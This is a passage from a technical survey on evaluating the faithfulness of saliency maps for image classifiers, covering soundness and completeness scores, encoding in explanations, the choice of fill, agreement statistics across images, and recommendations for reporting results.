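The strongly smoothed mask for "desk" has a completeness of 0.65/0.67, or about 0.97. The weakly smoothed masks have the highest insertion score for "desk", but they also more than double the probability of "desktop computer", from 0.13 to 0.29, so their soundness is only 0.44.

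### Comparing methods on both scores

Gupta and colleagues' method learns a separate mask for each image and label. During the search, it replaces the hidden pixels with those of a random training photograph instead of a plain colour, and it looks for a small mask that keeps the label's probability high on average over many such photographs. This is harder than with a grey fill, because the visible pixels have to outweigh whatever the other photograph contains. A penalty on total variation keeps the mask smooth. The method also learns the mask on a coarse grid, then upsamples (enlarges) it to the size of the photograph.

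The researchers tested this method and several others with a ResNet50 on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette. The insertion test used a grey fill for every method.

| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| New method, default settings | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New method, weaker smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| New method, no upsampling | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| New method, grey fill during the search | 0.64 | 0.76 |
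| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| iGOS++ | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Blob in the centre of the image | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

iGOS++ is another method that optimises masks, and gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. The new method did best overall. Its search optimises something close to completeness, so the high completeness is no surprise. It doesn't owe this to a matching fill, though, because the version that used grey in both the search and the test did much worse.

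The two controls show that either score can mislead when read alone. A random map had a soundness of 0.69, better than Fong and Vedaldi's method, because a map that supports no label in particular won't support a wrong one. A blob in the centre of every image had better completeness than four published methods. Objects in these photographs are usually near the centre. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on corners cut from the photographs, the blob's completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.50 and its soundness from 0.71 to 0.54.

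Smoothing and upsampling the masks greatly increased soundness. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, masks made with neither had a completeness of 0.97 and a soundness of 0.19. With the smoothness penalty, completeness fell to 0.76 and soundness rose to 0.70. Adding upsampling as well gave 0.71 and 0.75. Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of completeness as small, which is fair for Imagenette but understates the loss on ImageNet.

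Earlier researchers used smoothing mostly to make masks look natural, which only justifies calling them plausible. The soundness results justify smoothing by the model's own behaviour. An optimiser restricted to large connected areas has less freedom to draw a frog or to pick out scattered evidence for one. Gupta and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, with the inputs shuffled at random and each mask limited to one unbroken stretch of them. If the stretch is long enough, it very probably contains a representative mixture of evidence, so it supports the original answer and not the opposite one.

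### One mask for every label

Phang and colleagues' method matched the best soundness in the table without ever making a mask to justify a wrong label. It makes one mask per image and returns it whatever label the evaluator asks about. A mask that shows a desk won't raise the probability of "frog", so soundness is high. This barely lowers completeness, because most labels have a probability below 0.01 and count as fully complete.

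Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating", though they accept it may be unintentional. When they made their own method reuse one mask in the same way, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness didn't fall. To detect the shortcut, they calculated completeness only for labels other than the top prediction, on images where the second most likely label had a probability of at least 0.01. Both methods that reused one mask scored badly on this measure.

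"Cheating" seems too harsh a word for a method meant only to explain the model's actual prediction. But a high soundness score for such a method is not evidence that its masks are free of artifacts, since nobody has used it to search for masks that justify a wrong label. The same applies to attention rollout and other methods whose maps don't depend on the class.

### Answers hidden in the choice of pixels

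Jethani and colleagues found a related failure in which some explainers, trained together with the model that receives their masks, encode the prediction in those masks. In the one-pixel example, the partner model classified 96 percent of the digits correctly, but their independent evaluator, EVAL-X, got 11.4 percent right from the same pixels, barely better than guessing.

They also prove that one pixel is always enough for such a code if every image has a definite label and there are at least as many pixels as classes. The digit images meet the second condition, with 784 pixels and ten classes. The failure also appeared on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. Using the explanations from three explainers trained this way, the partner models reached at least 73 percent accuracy, but EVAL-X reached only 52 to 54 percent.

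Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a precise definition. An explanation method encodes if, for some of its explanations:

P(label | values shown, and the fact that the method chose those pixels) ≠ P(label | values shown)

In the simplest example, the method shows one pixel from the right half of the picture for a dog and one from the left half for a cat. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common and the pixel is always black background. Its value then gives no information about the animal, so the probability of "dog" given a black pixel on the right is 0.5. Once we also know that the method chose this pixel, the probability is 1. A method that always shows the same region can't encode the label this way, because its choice never varies.

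Encoding can be much harder to notice when the highlighted pixels do matter. Puli and colleagues built pictures from a coloured area and two animal photographs, one above the other. The upper animal determined the label if the colour was blue, and the lower one did if it was red. An explainer can use the colour to select the animal that determines the label, then show only that animal. Suppose it shows a dog at the top, and that both colours and both animals are equally common. The dog alone gives "dog" a probability of 0.75, because half the time the hidden lower animal determines the label. Knowing that the explainer selected the upper animal raises the probability to 1, because it reveals that the colour was blue. The mask looks sensible, but it leaves out the colour, which is needed to tell which animal determines the label.

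EVAL-X scored this explanation at −0.41, better than the −0.61 of a method that always showed the lower animal (higher is better). Puli and colleagues therefore developed STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × information in the choice

The last term measures how much, on average, the choice of pixels reveals about the label beyond what their values reveal. With α set to 20, the encoding explanation dropped to −0.87 and the fixed one stayed at −0.61. This ranking is right if the aim is to detect encoding, but it is less clear that the fixed explanation is more useful, since it shows an irrelevant animal half the time. The penalty also has to be estimated with trained models, and those estimates can be wrong.

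EVAL-X can also miss more deliberate codes. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) selected words from film reviews solely to signal the predicted label, and EVAL-X still gave those selections good scores.

### Training a classifier to resist misleading masks

Another response is to train the classifier against misleading selections. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain sea and sky. A selector could show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and a classifier trained with it would learn to label sea as "boat" and sky as "island". The paper adds a rival selector trained to make the classifier choose the wrong class. This selector can show the sky from a picture of a boat, and the classifier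 then outputs "island". To avoid such mistakes, the classifier learns to output "don't know" when shown only sea or sky, so the helpful selector has to show something more specific, such as the boat.

In this setting, completeness is the share of images that the classifier gets right with the helpful selector, and soundness is the share for which the rival selector fails to make it choose a wrong class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, high values of both guarantee informative selections. For example, if completeness and soundness are both 95 percent, average precision is at least 90 percent, provided that the classes are equally common, the two selectors are equally capable and the features are not correlated in ways that weaken the guarantee. Precision here is the chance that another image containing the selected feature belongs to the same class.

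Nobody can yet confirm that the condition about correlations holds for a real dataset, and the proof covers only two classes, with one correct label per image. The approach also produces a new classifier, so it can't fix a doubtful explanation of an existing classifier.

### Images with evidence for several labels

The demand for soundness makes most sense when an image supports only one label. Gupta and colleagues also examined photographs that contained both elephants and zebras. A classifier may assign very high confidence to one animal even though the other is clearly visible. Gupta and colleagues' method made a different mask for each label, while Phang and colleagues' method made a single mask that included both animals.

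A correct mask can have poor soundness when a photograph has more than one correct label. Suppose the classifier gives "elephant" 0.90 and "zebra" 0.05, and a mask made for "zebra" shows only the zebra. If its insertion score is 0.60, its soundness is 0.05/0.60, or about 0.08. Yet the mask shows the evidence that someone asking about zebras would want to see. The probability of "zebra" was low on the full photograph mainly because the elephant competed with the zebra. "Desk" and "desktop computer" can also both be true of one photograph, so the low soundness in that example is weaker evidence of a fault than in the frog example. Gupta and colleagues leave the extension to images with several correct labels as an open question.

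Even the frog mask may faithfully show which pixels could make this classifier predict "frog", because the classifier did respond to it. The low soundness means that passing a keep-only test is weaker evidence that the kept pixels caused the original prediction, but it doesn't prove that the mask for "bird" is wrong.

Hiding contrary evidence can also exaggerate the probability of the label the model did predict. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, imagine a hospital note that gives a patient a 55 percent chance of readmission. If an explanation leaves out "denies" where the note says the patient denies chest pain, the chance may appear to be 80 percent. They advise readers of class-specific maps to also look at the maps for all the other classes, but concede that this may be an unrealistic burden. Class-specific maps are still useful for finding what raises or lowers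 the probability of one fixed class across many images.

### A cheaper check

Testing every label takes a lot of computation for methods that optimise masks. Gupta and colleagues ran 2,000 steps for each mask, with ten random photographs at each step, so the classifier had to process 20,000 altered images per mask. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet labels for a single photograph would require 20 million altered images. Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass per label, so most of its computation would go to the insertion tests.

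Gupta and colleagues suggest testing only the most likely labels, and in several experiments used only the top two. This is a sensible start, but it can miss the worst failures, because a label with a probability of 0.00001 may rank far down the list. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest the difference can be large. With the strongest smoothing, soundness was 0.57 for the top two labels but 0.19 for the worst of all ten. Part of the gap may come from the range of mask sizes, which was narrower in the test with all ten labels. Without smoothing, the worst of the ten labels gave a soundness of 0.10, the lowest value possible with the threshold of 0.1 used there. For nearly every photograph, the method could find a mask that made the classifier almost certain of some wrong label.

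A reasonable compromise is to test the top two or three labels plus a few unlikely ones, drawn at random before anyone looks at the maps. Testing four labels for a photograph would take 80,000 altered images with the optimised masks, instead of 20 million. The evaluator should set aside labels for objects that are really in the picture, and check that the method doesn't return the same map for every label. The insertion scores are also worth reporting because they don't depend on the thresholds. If the maps for absent objects score nearly as high as the map for the predicted class, the keep-only result for that class is very weak evidence about what the model used.

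## Checking the metric itself, and reading results that disagree

Nobody has the correct saliency map for an ordinary photograph, so evaluators can't check a faithfulness score against one. They can still check whether useless maps get poor scores, and whether the ranking of methods stays the same when the test changes.

### Controls for any comparison

A random map ranks the pixels by chance. If a score can't separate it from a real saliency map, the score is no evidence for the real one. A single random order can score well by luck, so Tomsett and colleagues averaged the results of 100. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that common removal tests often fail this check. A test that crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle around the top-ranked pixels, much as Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric does, clearly separated random pixels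 from real maps only on a vision transformer. This is unsurprising for noisy maps, because their top tenth usually includes pixels near all four sides of the photograph, which makes the rectangle nearly the whole image.

Almost constant maps are a useful control for scores that multiply the photograph by the map. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map does little more than dim it. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, the map's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods, although ADCC was meant to catch tricks like Fake-CAM. This follows from the formula for ADCC, since the map has perfect coherency and a complexity of 0.5. If dimming lowers the probability by 10 percent, ADCC is 3/(1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9), or 0.73. The map scored low on ROAD, which uses only the ranking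 of the pixels.

An edge detector is a harder control to beat than a random map. Its output depends on the photograph but not on the model, so its score shows how much of a good result can come from the image alone. That score needn't be zero, since classifiers do use outlines. But if an explanation method scores no better than the edge detector, its score is no evidence that its explanations reflect anything about this model.

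The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with a second fill and in both removal orders, since either can change the ranking. Changing the fill changed the ranking in the studies by Poolpol and colleagues and by Picard and colleagues, though the change in Poolpol's study was within the margin of error.

Finally, the average score over all images can hide how much the results vary. Suppose method A scores 0.02 higher than method B on average over 10,000 images, and the per-image differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√10,000, or 0.002, so the lead is ten times its standard error and A is clearly better on average. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, A wins on only 54 percent of the images, so its average lead is of very little use to someone who has to explain one particular scan.

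### Do images agree on which method is best?

Tomsett and colleagues were the first to study this problem systematically for saliency scores, using methods from psychological testing. They treated each image as a rater who ranks the explanation methods, and asked how well the raters agreed. The usual statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

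Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, and 0 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable.

They used one convolutional network and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 86 percent of which the network classified correctly. They compared four explanation methods and an edge detector. Gradient × input and SHAP give pixels positive or negative scores, while plain gradient size and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) give only positive ones. The metrics were AOPC with each removal order and a simpler metric that removes single pixels and correlates the resulting drops with the pixels' saliency. The table shows alpha for the two AOPC metrics after 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, have been removed.

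| Score | Mean colour, edge detector included | Random colours, edge detector included | Mean colour, edge detector excluded | Random colours, edge detector excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value was 0.48, which means that the rankings from different images disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. This value is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked near the bottom for most images. Among the real methods alone, the highest value was 0.37.

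A low alpha doesn't prove that a score is faulty. If two methods are about equally good, or each is better on a different kind of image, even a perfect score would rank them differently from one image to the next. Alpha does show how well we can predict the ranking on a new image, and here we couldn't predict it well. AOPC scores also varied with the type of image. Maps of frogs generally scored better than other maps when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and worse when the least relevant were removed first.

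Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the scores agreed on which images a method had explained well. For each method, they correlated pairs of scores over all the images. The correlation between the single-pixel score and AOPC was between 0.00 and 0.34 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and between −0.09 and −0.22 when the least relevant pixels were removed first. A low AOPC is good in the second case, so the negative correlations indicate weak agreement.

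The two versions of AOPC were positively correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. This is a real disagreement, because the images on which SHAP did well in one removal order tended to be those on which it did badly in the other. A likely reason is that some predictions collapse easily whichever pixels are removed, which raises both versions of AOPC. Subtracting one from the other would cancel much of this effect.

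The method rankings also disagreed. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input ranked first if the mean colour replaced them, and SHAP ranked first if random colours did. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition did best with both fills, and gradient × input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons for this reversal. The first is that edge detection gives its lowest scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing part of a plain sky with the mean colour removes little that the classifier needs. The second concerns negative saliency. Gradient × input and SHAP rank the most negative pixels as "least relevant". Removing these pixels did more harm than removing random ones, although they supposedly count against the class and should be safe to remove. The network was more than 99 percent confident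 on 59 percent of the images, which leaves hardly any room for evidence against the class. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80 percent, both methods did better than random.

These results come from one network and one set of tiny images, and the researchers present them as an example of what can go wrong, not as a general judgment of these scores. They recommend that evaluators run the same checks on their own model and data, which takes little extra work because the checks need only the per-image scores they have already calculated.

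### A consistent score can still be wrong

High agreement between images would not by itself make a score valid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applied the same statistics to scores based on mosaics of four photographs, two of the class being explained and two of other classes. One of the scores, precision, is the share of positive saliency that falls on the two photographs of the class being explained. For ResNet50 and mosaics of cats and sports cars, alpha was 0.88, far above any value in the CIFAR-10 study. It was 0.71 for mosaics from all ImageNet classes, and below 0.6 for another network, VGG11.

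But a method that highlighted just one pixel could get a perfect score, as Fresz and colleagues themselves point out. If the pixel is in one of the right photographs, precision is 100 percent, and this would be true of every mosaic. Precision is a localization measure with the same weaknesses as the other proxies, and a high alpha doesn't fix them.

Agreement between scores can mislead when the scores are variants of one another. *DocXEval* (2026) compared scores for models that read documents. Versions of Faithfulness Correlation that altered 20, 40 and 60 percent of the input agreed strongly with one another, but infidelity did not correlate with any of the other faithfulness scores. Reporting all three versions is a useful check on the effect of the percentage altered, but it doesn't provide three independent pieces of evidence.

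### Using an adversarial image as the fill

In *AIM* (Adversarial Information Masking), Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) propose a fill meant to make the test more reliable. The fill comes from an adversarial image, a copy of the photograph with small changes chosen to make a network answer wrongly. A program adds slight random noise to the photograph, then uses the network's gradients to shift every pixel in the direction that increases the error for the correct label. It repeats the shift ten times, keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The researchers choose this distance so that replacing the whole photograph with the adversarial copy reduces the network's accuracy to about the level of guessing.

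For the removal test, the evaluator replaces the selected pixels with the corresponding pixels from the adversarial image. This avoids grey holes and hard edges, but it adds misleading evidence as well as removing evidence, so the result depends partly on how vulnerable the network is to an attack on the selected pixels.

Hsieh and colleagues compared AIM with a zero fill and with interpolation modelled on ROAD. They used three convolutional networks on pet photographs, ImageNet and brain scans, and other networks on sound and EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The next table gives some of the image results, averaged over datasets and networks. "Gap" is the average difference in accuracy between the two removal orders. "Fall" is the average loss of accuracy when the most relevant pixels are removed first. Both are shares of the accuracy lost when the whole image is replaced,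 and higher is better.

| Map | Gap, AIM | Gap, interpolation | Gap, zero | Fall, AIM | Fall, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.536 | 0.728 | 0.758 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.555 | 0.724 | 0.762 |
| Plain gradients | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.314 | 0.667 | 0.826 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 | 0.527 | 0.763 |

Hsieh and colleagues use the random map's gap to check the fill, because a map without information should have no gap. AIM and the zero fill both pass on images. Almost any fill should pass, since the first and last tenths of a random order are both random tenths of the image, so a small gap doesn't show that the fill is harmless. A large gap would suggest that there were too few random maps, or that the program treats the two ends of the ranking differently.

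The drop in the random map's score is more informative. With the zero fill it scored 0.763, almost the same as Grad-CAM's 0.762, so a test that only removed the most relevant pixels would not have distinguished Grad-CAM from chance. With AIM, Grad-CAM scored well above the random map, 0.724 to 0.527.

The best method changed with the fill in all six kinds of test. For images the change means little. Smooth Grad-CAM++ came first with AIM and Grad-CAM with the other two fills, but they were never more than 0.02 apart, and the gaps varied by 0.1 or more between datasets and networks. The effect was much larger for spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a sound over time. Plain gradients had the largest gap of all methods with interpolation, 0.657, but only 0.003 with AIM, about the same as a random map's.

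Hsieh and colleagues also ranked the methods separately for each removal order and correlated the two rankings. AIM had the highest correlation in 30 of 48 combinations of data, network and type of feature, but in only 5 of the 9 for images. Interpolation had the highest in the other four, including all three ImageNet networks, where its correlations were 0.76 to 0.82 and AIM's were 0.49 to 0.61. With the zero fill, the two rankings on ImageNet were partly reversed, with correlations from −0.31 to −0.62. So for ordinary photographs, these results support interpolation at least as well as AIM, and they fit the better agreement that ROAD's fill produced on CIFAR-10. However, the researchers warn that interpolation can produce consistent rankings by leaving some of the evidence in place.

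### Does AIM favour gradient maps?

AIM uses the network's gradients to make the fill, which could favour explanation methods that also use gradients. Suppose a linear model gives three pixels weights of 1, 2 and −2, and the fill shifts each pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the output. The shifts lower the output by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The correct ranking for this fill therefore depends only on the size of the weights, which is the size of the gradient, and not on brightness. AIM takes ten steps through a network that isn't linear, so the match won't be exact, but maps of gradient size should still have some advantage.

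The results for sound and EEG fit this expectation. With AIM, a plain or smoothed gradient method ranked as the most faithful in all five kinds of test on such data. These methods ranked first in only two of the five with interpolation and in two with the zero fill. In the rest, the top method was integrated gradients or gradient × input, which also take the input's values into account.

The same arithmetic explains the score of 0.003 for plain gradients on spectrograms. Those maps kept their signs, so the ranking ran from the largest positive gradients to the largest negative ones. AIM does equal damage at both ends, which leaves no gap between the two orders. When Hsieh and colleagues ignored the signs, the gap rose from 0.003 to 0.427.

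The image results show little indication of bias. The researchers ignored the signs of the values in all the image maps, and the class activation methods still beat plain gradients with AIM. Grad-CAM led by 0.17 with both AIM and interpolation, and by 0.24 with the zero fill. Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but takes them with respect to activations inside the network rather than the pixels. A stricter check would use images in which the evidence is known, and Hsieh and colleagues list such tests as future work.

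Until then, AIM seems more useful as a second fill than as the only one. It disrupts images very differently from a plain colour or a blur, so a result that holds for both kinds of fill is more convincing.

### Two dogs

The two fills in the spectrogram result may both have measured accurately and still disagreed, because they measured different things. AIM measured how much harm a shift in the worst direction does, and the zero fill measured how much the model depends on the original value. Such a disagreement can occur even with a perfect fill and a model whose every response we know.

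For a photograph of two dogs, a classifier might give "dog" a probability of 0.95 if it can recognise at least one head, and 0.10 if it can't. One explanation method returns a mask of the whole left dog. Another returns thin strips across both heads. The strips are too narrow to show a dog on their own, but removing them makes both heads unrecognisable.

| Mask | Probability with only the mask visible | Probability with the mask removed |
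|---|---|---|
| The left dog | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Strips across both heads | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both heads | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The left dog passes the keep-only test perfectly but fails the removal test completely, because the right dog is still there. The strips have the opposite results. Both tests are valid, and more images, smaller steps or a better fill would not change these results. The keep-only test measures whether the selected pixels are enough for the prediction, while the removal test measures whether the prediction holds without them.

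A mask of both heads passes both tests. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls such an explanation complete. It better shows where all the evidence is, but it needs a larger mask and no longer shows that one dog would have been enough.

Many photographs have more than one sufficient region. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90 percent of the network's original confidence. About 30 percent had more than one such set, even though two sets counted as different only if they shared at most one patch. The idea comes from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020). *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) found the same difficulty in satellite images, where evidence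 for a class such as forest can cover most of the picture.

Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about removal orders in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, using a photograph of a ship. One map highlights pixels scattered over the ship, the sea and the sky, and another covers the important areas completely. The scattered map does badly when the most relevant pixels are removed first, because plenty of the ship, sea and sky remains. It does well when the least relevant pixels are removed first, because what remains includes a little of every part of the scene. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to overlapping information in the image, not to an error that a better test would remove.

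This limits what we can conclude from agreement between the two orders. A fill that raises agreement has probably removed some distortion, especially if the rankings were reversed before. But perfect agreement shouldn't be the goal, because even a correct test would rank the left dog and the strips differently in the two orders.

### Separating error from a different question

When two scores disagree, the evaluator can first vary settings that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as the random seed, how ties are broken, the number of steps and which half of the test images is used. If the ranking does change, the disagreement is at least partly measurement error, and more images or smaller steps should reduce it.

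*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a short procedure for comparing explanation methods that disagree, which also works for scores that disagree. The evaluator first checks that both used the same model output and the same pixels or regions, then compares their fills, and then repeats each calculation with more computation to estimate its error. A disagreement should be called substantive only if it remains after these checks.

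Differences caused by the fill are the hardest to classify. If black and mean grey are both meant to represent missing pixels, a difference between their results is measurement error. But a doctor may want to know how a scan differs from a healthy one, and then replacing a region with healthy tissue tests something different from replacing it with black. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that dependence on the fill is a failure only if a researcher doesn't state the fill or presents the result as independent of it. This is right when the fill defines the question, but too lenient when the network responds mainly to the holes, as it does with black patches on the breast MRI scans.

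### The parts of a faithfulness score

In their framework for such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. In the example of the two dogs, the left dog scores better on sufficiency and the strips score better on comprehensiveness. The paper proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity are all rank-non-equivalent to one another. The definition requires only one such case, so the proof doesn't show how often the measures disagree in practice.

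The framework divides a faithfulness score into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment rule defines what counts as a good response to each one, and the aggregation combines the assessments into one number. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight existing scores this way, and each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table describes five of the eight as they apply to images.

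| Score | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The image with only the mask visible | The probability should stay high | None, as there is one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The image with the mask removed | The probability should fall | None, as there is one comparison |
| Insertion | Images with more and more top-ranked pixels restored | The probability should be high | Average |
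| Infidelity | Images with random changes | The saliency values should predict the change in output | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Images without random sets of pixels, all of one size | Pairs each drop in output with the total saliency removed | Correlation |

This framework makes it easier to see why scores disagree. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use different comparisons, so they can rank masks differently. Infidelity and Faithfulness Correlation both examine saliency values, but doubling every value in a map can change its infidelity but not its correlation. The framework covers only tests of a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR.

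Because these choices remain open, Shanklin and colleagues regard faithfulness as a shared but incomplete requirement, and they want evaluators to justify their choice of score by how people will use the explanation.

### Does the use settle the choice?

Their main example is credit. A US lender that refuses a loan must notify the applicant of the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with Shapley values. These divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved applicant among the factors in the application. The approved applicant plays the same role as the fill in an image test, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice helps to choose this applicant. Someone who only just qualified is a better comparison than an excellent applicant, because the notice should tell people where they fell short.

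An explanation's purpose doesn't resolve every disagreement. Suppose a short credit history and a high card balance add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of the joint factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and enquiries. If the high balance was a clerical error, correcting it would remove all 4 points, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

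Removing one factor at a time would solve this problem but create another. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. This is the same problem as in the case of the two dogs, and Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a general rule for it. Their framework only shows which choice the evaluator has to justify.

To get a better single score, Domeniconi and colleagues propose ARCC, which keeps the ADCC formula but replaces its Average Drop term with ROAD. In their tests on coloured shapes, ARCC had the highest correlation with the known answer. On the FunnyBirds images, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and Average Drop did worst on both datasets. Guo and colleagues instead rank methods by their average position across ten scores.

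This work is useful when the problem is measurement error. If a map of 0.5s scores well on a metric, that metric is unsuitable for any use. But a more reliable metric can't resolve the disagreement over the two dogs, because measurement error didn't cause it. The tests with coloured shapes don't expose this problem because each picture has only one shape to find.

Averaging can hide the disagreement. In one of Guo and colleagues' ImageNet comparisons, their method DeepFaith had the best average rank, 2.9, compared with 6.5 for occlusion. But occlusion scored higher on insertion, 0.85 compared with 0.57. Someone looking for a few regions that are enough for the prediction would have had reason to choose occlusion, despite its worse average rank.

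Under Qin and colleagues' definition, one method is better than another only if its selection is no larger, the model is at least as accurate when only that selection is kept, and the model is no more accurate when it is removed. If neither method meets all three conditions against the other, the two are "incomparable". This will often be the right conclusion, but a developer who has to pick a method will still need to decide which test matters more.

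An evaluator can combine the two approaches by first choosing the question based on the use, then using the controls to find which available score answers it most reliably. The risk is that a researcher can find a use to justify whichever score came out best. Choosing the main score before seeing any results, as Kakati and Puhan did with their main fill, largely prevents this.

### What to report

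For every evaluation, researchers should report the model, the output being scored, the fill, the size of the removed units and the number of images. Which other details they should report depends on the claim they are making.

- If the claim is that certain pixels are enough for the prediction, report the probability with only those pixels visible, next to the original probability and the size of the mask. Add the result for random masks of the same size and similar shape, for a second fill, and for masks that the same method makes for wrong labels. It is also worth testing slightly larger masks. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* shows a set of pixels that a classifier labels "ladybug", and adding just 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt.
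- If the claim is that the prediction needed certain pixels, report how far the probability falls without them, and how far it falls without random regions of the same size and similar shape. Use a second fill here too. If the probability hardly changes, check whether the remaining pixels are enough on their own before concluding that the model ignored the removed ones.
- If the claim is that one method beats another, use the same images, model, fill and removal units for both, and name the main score in advance. Report the two removal orders separately, with the results for random maps and an edge detector. Give the average difference with its confidence interval and the share of images on which the better method won. If the winner changes with the fill or the removal order, limit the claim to the settings in which it held.
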